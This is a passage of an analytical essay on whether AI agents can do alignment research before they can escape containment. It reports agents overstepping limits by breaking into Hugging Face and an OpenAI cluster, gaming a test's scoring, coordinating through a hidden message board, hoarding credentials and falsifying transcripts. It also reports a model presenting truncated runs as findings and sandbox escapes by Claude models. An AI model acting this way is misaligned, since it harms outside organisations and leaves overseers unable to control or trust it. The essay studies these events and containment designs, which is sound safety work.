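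This was a hard test because Epoch AI compared the models with a successful piece of human research rather than a typical attempt. Many human researchers given the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good as SDPO.

### Two unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a different design, which the researchers call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main question from each of two papers that weren't yet public, and each paper's authors graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPU time and full access to the web.

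The researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 researchers who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it tried no others and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

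The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the authors later made. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again from a different idea, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them. Other agents have been less careful. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a study of 135 AI-written papers in which only three of nine agents produced a paper that passed an integrity review.

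Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same research questions in their own way. The researchers who led the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, as they acknowledge. And the agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up failures. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when Kirgis and colleagues used it to repeat one of the projects with different software. It also spent all $3,000 of its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

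### Conceptual alignment work

The personas project is the closest of these tests to alignment research. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute set the question and graded the answer. The subject matters for alignment because training can change a model's character in ways nobody intended. The graders found one of the agent's results potentially interesting. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

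This was still empirical work. The agent didn't have to write a theory of alignment or find the flaw in someone else's, so the test is only indirect evidence about conceptual research. That evidence isn't encouraging, because the agent chose badly even though it could run experiments to find out which of its ideas were wrong, and a theorist often has to choose without experiments.

AIs may do better at criticism. The AI reviewers noticed, for example, that the personas agent had picked its examples by hand, which was one of the graders' main complaints. But they listed serious flaws among many trivial ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. A fairer test would be whether AI reviewers can tell sound alignment proposals from subtly flawed ones.

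### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI also grades models on its own staff's work, using the standard it applies to employees. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgement.

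One of Astra's mistakes would be particularly serious in alignment research. In a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a safety test, the same mistake could make a model look safe by cutting it off before it had a chance to misbehave.

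Epoch AI tested six models again in November, including the two that led its index of general capability. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. That is a problem for Leike's suggestion that AIs could make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas and keeping the interesting ones, since an AI has to recognise a good result to keep it.

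The verdict slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch AI had already dropped the simple task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it and the staff now partly automate it. If Epoch AI removes tasks once AI can do them, the models will always fail most of those that remain. Two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

### Designing experiments with a clear goal

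AIs aren't bad at every kind of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight scored problems in AI research to test how well models design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. The models only described the experiments they wanted, and a separate coding agent carried them out, so their programming skill made no difference. Twenty-four human experts used the same coding agent and had the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. Each problem had at least two human attempts, and the best one was the standard for the models.

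Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each researcher needed to reach a given result. If the best human took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the humans' cost. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, but it suggests the model was better than the experts at deciding what to try next.

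This is progress on a skill that many people call research taste. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, but their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months. The problems were also designed to give quick feedback. Together with the other tests, this suggests that AIs can choose good experiments when they can soon see from a score which choices were right, but go wrong when they have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

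### Whether people can supply the judgement

A pessimist could conclude that alignment research needs abilities these models don't have, so the usefulness threshold is higher than the successes on measurable problems suggest. An optimist could reply that the models mainly lack judgement, which people can provide.

Companies already work the way the optimist describes. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, AIs propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This seems to work well for capabilities. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (described in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the acceleration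 to AI doing research and development, although its estimate is very uncertain. An AI can therefore speed up research a great deal even if it can't complete a research project alone.

People may not have to make many of the decisions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says humans make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of its research. But a few decisions can determine whether a project succeeds. In the study by Kirgis's team, an expert could have looked at the agents' work after the first day and told them to go back and test their best idea on real data. Nobody tried this because the study was about what agents could do alone. The experiment would be inexpensive and would show whether an hour of human guidance is enough to rescue a week of an agent's work.

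Checking the work could take much longer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Suppose judgement takes up a fifth of researchers' time, and AI does everything else a hundred times faster. Research as a whole would then be about 4.8 times faster. If people also had to spend as much time checking misleading write-ups as they spend on judgement, it would be only about 2.5 times faster.

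The optimist's reply is convincing for most empirical alignment research, where experts can see that a dataset is too small or that an agent gave up too early. It fails where the experts' own judgement is poor. For example, people can't reliably tell whether a set of tests rules out scheming, so they can't supply that judgement to an AI. The AI would have to judge this better than its supervisors, but AIs in these research tests judged worse than people on much easier questions.

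Training might close the gap. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train the agents. But an agent trained this way might learn to please the reviewers instead of doing better research. In the study, both agents already gave too much weight to their most lenient reviewer and cited its approval in their final reports.

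### Superhuman mathematics and weak judgement

In the same year that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, AI agents couldn't write an acceptable conference paper on questions that small teams of researchers had answered. A model can practise on huge numbers of mathematical problems and get reliable feedback each time, because a computer can check proofs. Research judgement takes much longer to practise, since each attempt takes days and even experts may disagree about whether it was any good.

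People also count the results differently. OpenAI's October release counted as a success even though the model fully solved only about 6% of its problems. An AI with that success rate would fail at both of two problems 88% of the time, so Kirgis and colleagues could easily have missed an ability that rare. However, the graders' complaints were about poor experiments and conclusions that didn't follow from them, not about bad luck with hard questions. In mathematics, a proof checker would have rejected such conclusions.

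These results count against treating intelligence as a single quantity. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Those differences are small, but the November test of real work found a much bigger one. Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch AI's requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra only 65%, although their overall index scores are about the same. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it matches experts at many tasks and falls well behind people at parts of others.

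The strong correlations between benchmarks don't contradict this. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that people can score, so the general factor behind them may cover only such tasks, and research judgement could lie largely outside it. That makes uneven capability profiles more plausible than the benchmarks alone suggest, but it doesn't make the unevenness safe. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so training can improve hacking in the same way as mathematics. A long escape that depended on hiding from people would be more like open-ended research. An agent that abandons good ideas after five hours and loses track of its deadline would probably be bad at such an escape too.

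## Whether dangerous abilities arrived before useful safety research

Agents that can't yet finish an open-ended research project have already escaped from real sandboxes. In July 2026 hundreds of them broke into another company's computers. The break-in happened between the two experiments in which Claude agents made good progress on measurable alignment problems. If AIs could escape before they could do useful research, the optimist's range of AIs that are both safe and useful might not exist, at least with the containment companies now use.

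The table lists the research and the breaches in chronological order. A breach here means that a model went beyond the limits its testers intended, even if it didn't defeat any security.

| Date | Model | Best documented alignment contribution | Developer's assessment of dangerous abilities | Known breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Routine coding and transcript reading for Anthropic's alignment team | Released under ASL-3 precautions | None known |
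| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | New methods for weak-to-strong supervision (April) | Released under ASL-3 precautions | Early version entered a real outside system (January) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None known beyond general internal use | Too good at hacking for general release | Early version escaped a sandbox when told to try |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Methods that reduced ten alignment failures (August) | Trusted to answer hacking questions that Fable 5 blocks | None known |
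| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | None known | Strongest hacking ability of any model at the time | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 British test runs |
| July 2026 | OpenAI internal model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | None known | Still under test for hacking ability | Broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None known | Strongest hacking ability of any Anthropic release so far; alignment risk "low" | Low-severity sandbox breach in outside testing |
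| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | None known | Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity | None known |

ASL-3 is a set of precautions that Anthropic adopted in 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its models would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These precautions have little to do with models escaping.

The gaps in the third column probably reflect what companies publish more than what the models can do. A company is likely to use its strongest model for alignment work without reporting separately what that model contributed. Even so, the two models with the best documented results, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, were poor at writing exploits. This favours the optimist, because useful research didn't require a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

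### A model restricted for its hacking ability

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview's model card, which describes its abilities and risks, was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

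Epoch AI combined several hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The Mythos Preview figure is for the version that Glasswing members received. An earlier internal version was much weaker, so a sandbox that contained the model partway through its development might not have contained the finished one.

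The restriction was meant to stop people from misusing the model. It did not confine the model inside Anthropic, which used it heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. In one internal test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then did more than it had been asked to do. Mythos Preview had therefore shown by April that it could escape at least one real sandbox.

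Anthropic concluded in its risk assessment that the model had no dangerous goals of its own and couldn't deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. But the model was sometimes willing to misbehave to finish a difficult task. Three months later, the same willingness led OpenAI's agents to commit the most serious breach in the table.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. Some of the agents also got onto the internet. A team at the company noticed signs of this in late May, but the people who handled an early July outage of the service didn't understand what had been happening. They repaired the service, which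 happened to erase the messages, and restarted a set of hacking tests.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. One internal model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this, although agents running on Sol took part.

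Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and the company connected the two events the next day. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It has since deactivated the internal model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, which is more than half of those on the board but a small share of all the agents launched.

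The agents divided up the work, and one handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This confirms the worry that many copies can be dangerous at a level of ability where one copy isn't.

The group was also disorganised. Agents got in each other's way, and some refused to take part or tried to stop others from moving private data. One agent paused, reasoning that it had no permission to attack a real company. It went ahead after another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to proceed.

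### What the agents were trying to do

Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. According to METR, however, the agents could already work out the codes but believed that the scoring system would reject any code obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. In fact, the scoring system did not check how codes were obtained, and the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI agreed on this point in a later report, though it still described looking up solutions as a primary driver.

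Neither account attributes the attack to a wish to be free or to take power. Although the goal was only to pass a test, some agents still stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group later. Yudkowsky and MIRI have long predicted that an AI with almost any goal will find such things useful.

METR's numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at 7–13 July and had to rely on AI to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked. However, both reports agree on the outline of what happened.

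### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's models also entered other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in hacking tests built by the same outside company. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. Because Claude didn't have to break out of anything, these cases are better evidence of careless containment than of an ability to defeat containment.

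They also show how long a breach can go unnoticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases on 30 July. The fourth, involving the early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious, which suggests that such breaches are rare, provided Claude can reliably judge its own transcripts.

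In the British case, the internet connection was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

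After the summer's disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Mythos 5.1. It explained that the incidents had made it less certain.

### Ability and inclination

Anthropic also tests whether its models will leave a sandbox that is deliberately easy to escape. In its November results, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

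Mythos 5.2 is at least as good at hacking as its predecessors. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of 1,829 known security flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An engineer at Mozilla said that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. The fall from 39% to 3.1% therefore reflects a change in what the models are inclined to do, since their ability rose. Developers can evidently make a model much less likely to break out without making it less capable, which is good news for alignment. But this change doesn't take the model out of D, the set of systems that could defeat their containment and do serious harm if they tried.

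Some of the fall may come from models recognising the test. Using Anthropic's published results, cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test, and to act on that belief, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Recognising the test probably can't explain most of the fall, because Opus 5.5 left the sandbox almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2 and was less likely to act as if it were in a test. These percentages come from different tests, though, so the comparison is rough. Knowing about a test also doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI's agents knew they were in one, and their theories about the scoring led them to attack Hugging Face.

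At a rate of 3.1%, if 100 agents independently faced a situation like the one in the test, the chance that at least one would leave the sandbox is about 96%. One agent's decision can also influence the others, as it did in July. Real sandboxes should be harder to leave than the weakened one in the test, so the true rate is probably much lower, but companies run far more than 100 agents.

A model's inclinations depend partly on its setting. After the July incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The model's tendency to attack the company's infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

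Anthropic's safety case depends more on its models' inclinations than on containing them. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model that was severely misaligned in all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If there were such a model, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that a catastrophe would be prevented. Anthropic is preparing to work in what Carlsmith calls the spicy zone, where people rely on AIs not to use a dangerous option they have.

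### How to read the order of events

Claude was doing much of the routine work of Anthropic's alignment team by the end of 2025, before any breach in the table. If that work counts as useful safety research, it came first. Stronger results came after breaches had begun. In January an early Opus 4.6 entered an outside system by accident, and in April Anthropic published the weak-to-strong methods that agents running on Opus 4.6 had found. The first small trial of one model aligning a stronger one appeared in August, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face. No AI has come close to fully solving alignment.

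This order supports the pessimist on an important point. Models that had not solved alignment, and couldn't write an acceptable paper on a new question, escaped sandboxes that a leading company had tested and trusted. Escaping that kind of containment takes less ability than solving alignment. A developer who wants a confined AI to do all the work of solving alignment will need far better containment than OpenAI had in July.

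The optimist can reply that escaping a sandbox was only the first step. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and activity on the message board dropped sharply after many of their runs ended. In Mateusz's terms, they had escaped but were still interruptible. People found each of the known breaches and stopped the ones still in progress, and none led to a lasting loss of control. OpenAI had also left its production safeguards off during the tests. It says its existing monitoring system, which didn't cover these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

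That reply is convincing about these agents, which mostly wanted to pass a test, but weaker as a prediction about agents that want to stay free. Nine days passed between the agents' first use of stolen Hugging Face passwords and OpenAI's alarm, and seven months passed before anyone noticed what Opus 4.6 had done. An AI with longer-term aims could have used that time to hide or copy itself elsewhere. It is unknown whether these models could have done so, since they don't seem to have tried.

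The order of events also depends on how many agents companies ran in each kind of work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its hacking tests, while Anthropic's first alignment experiment used nine. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a serious breach. A test with 50,000 agents would produce about five breaches, and one with nine agents would almost certainly produce none. If companies had run alignment research on the same scale, it might have caused more breaches and also achieved more.

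OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and in August was still holding back its largest planned training run. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. A future group of agents with the same skills and more patience might wait until it could succeed, and so give no warning.

### What a strict oracle would have prevented

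Every model in the table that breached its limits was an agent with tools. A strict oracle can't install software, open a connection or leave a message for another copy, so none of these breaches could have happened in the same way. Even the mistake that left Claude connected to the internet would have been harmless, because an oracle couldn't have used the connection. The remaining danger would have come from people, who might run the oracle's code or follow its bad advice.

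The same restriction would have ruled out both of Anthropic's automated research experiments as the company ran them, because the agents relied on trial and error. An oracle also couldn't hold the long conversations that auditing agents use to find hidden behaviour in other models, unless a person relayed every message. It could still write proofs, criticise research plans, suggest experiments and produce training data for people to inspect.

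Some restrictions make an AI something between an oracle and an ordinary agent. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes giving some users only particular outputs from the model, such as a repair for a security flaw or an alert. The company reasons that users who never deal with the model directly can't easily steer it towards an attack. An alignment laboratory could do something similar by letting agents experiment freely on sealed computers and allowing only finished datasets, proofs or short reports to leave. This would protect the outside world from the agents' outputs, but the computers would still have to be secure enough to contain the agents.

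The July agents all depended on a shared service. If each agent had its own copy of the software it needed and no connection to anything else, it would have much less to attack and no way to recruit others. Research would probably suffer somewhat, as it did in Anthropic's second experiment when agents couldn't share findings.

Hacking tests are harder to restrict. Developers run them to find out whether a model is above the danger threshold, and the most serious breaches in the table happened during such tests. An oracle could describe an attack for people to try, but attacks usually take many attempts, so testing a model this way would underestimate what it could do as an agent. Developers have to give the model tools and something to attack to measure that ability. Until they do, they can't know how strong its containment needs to be.
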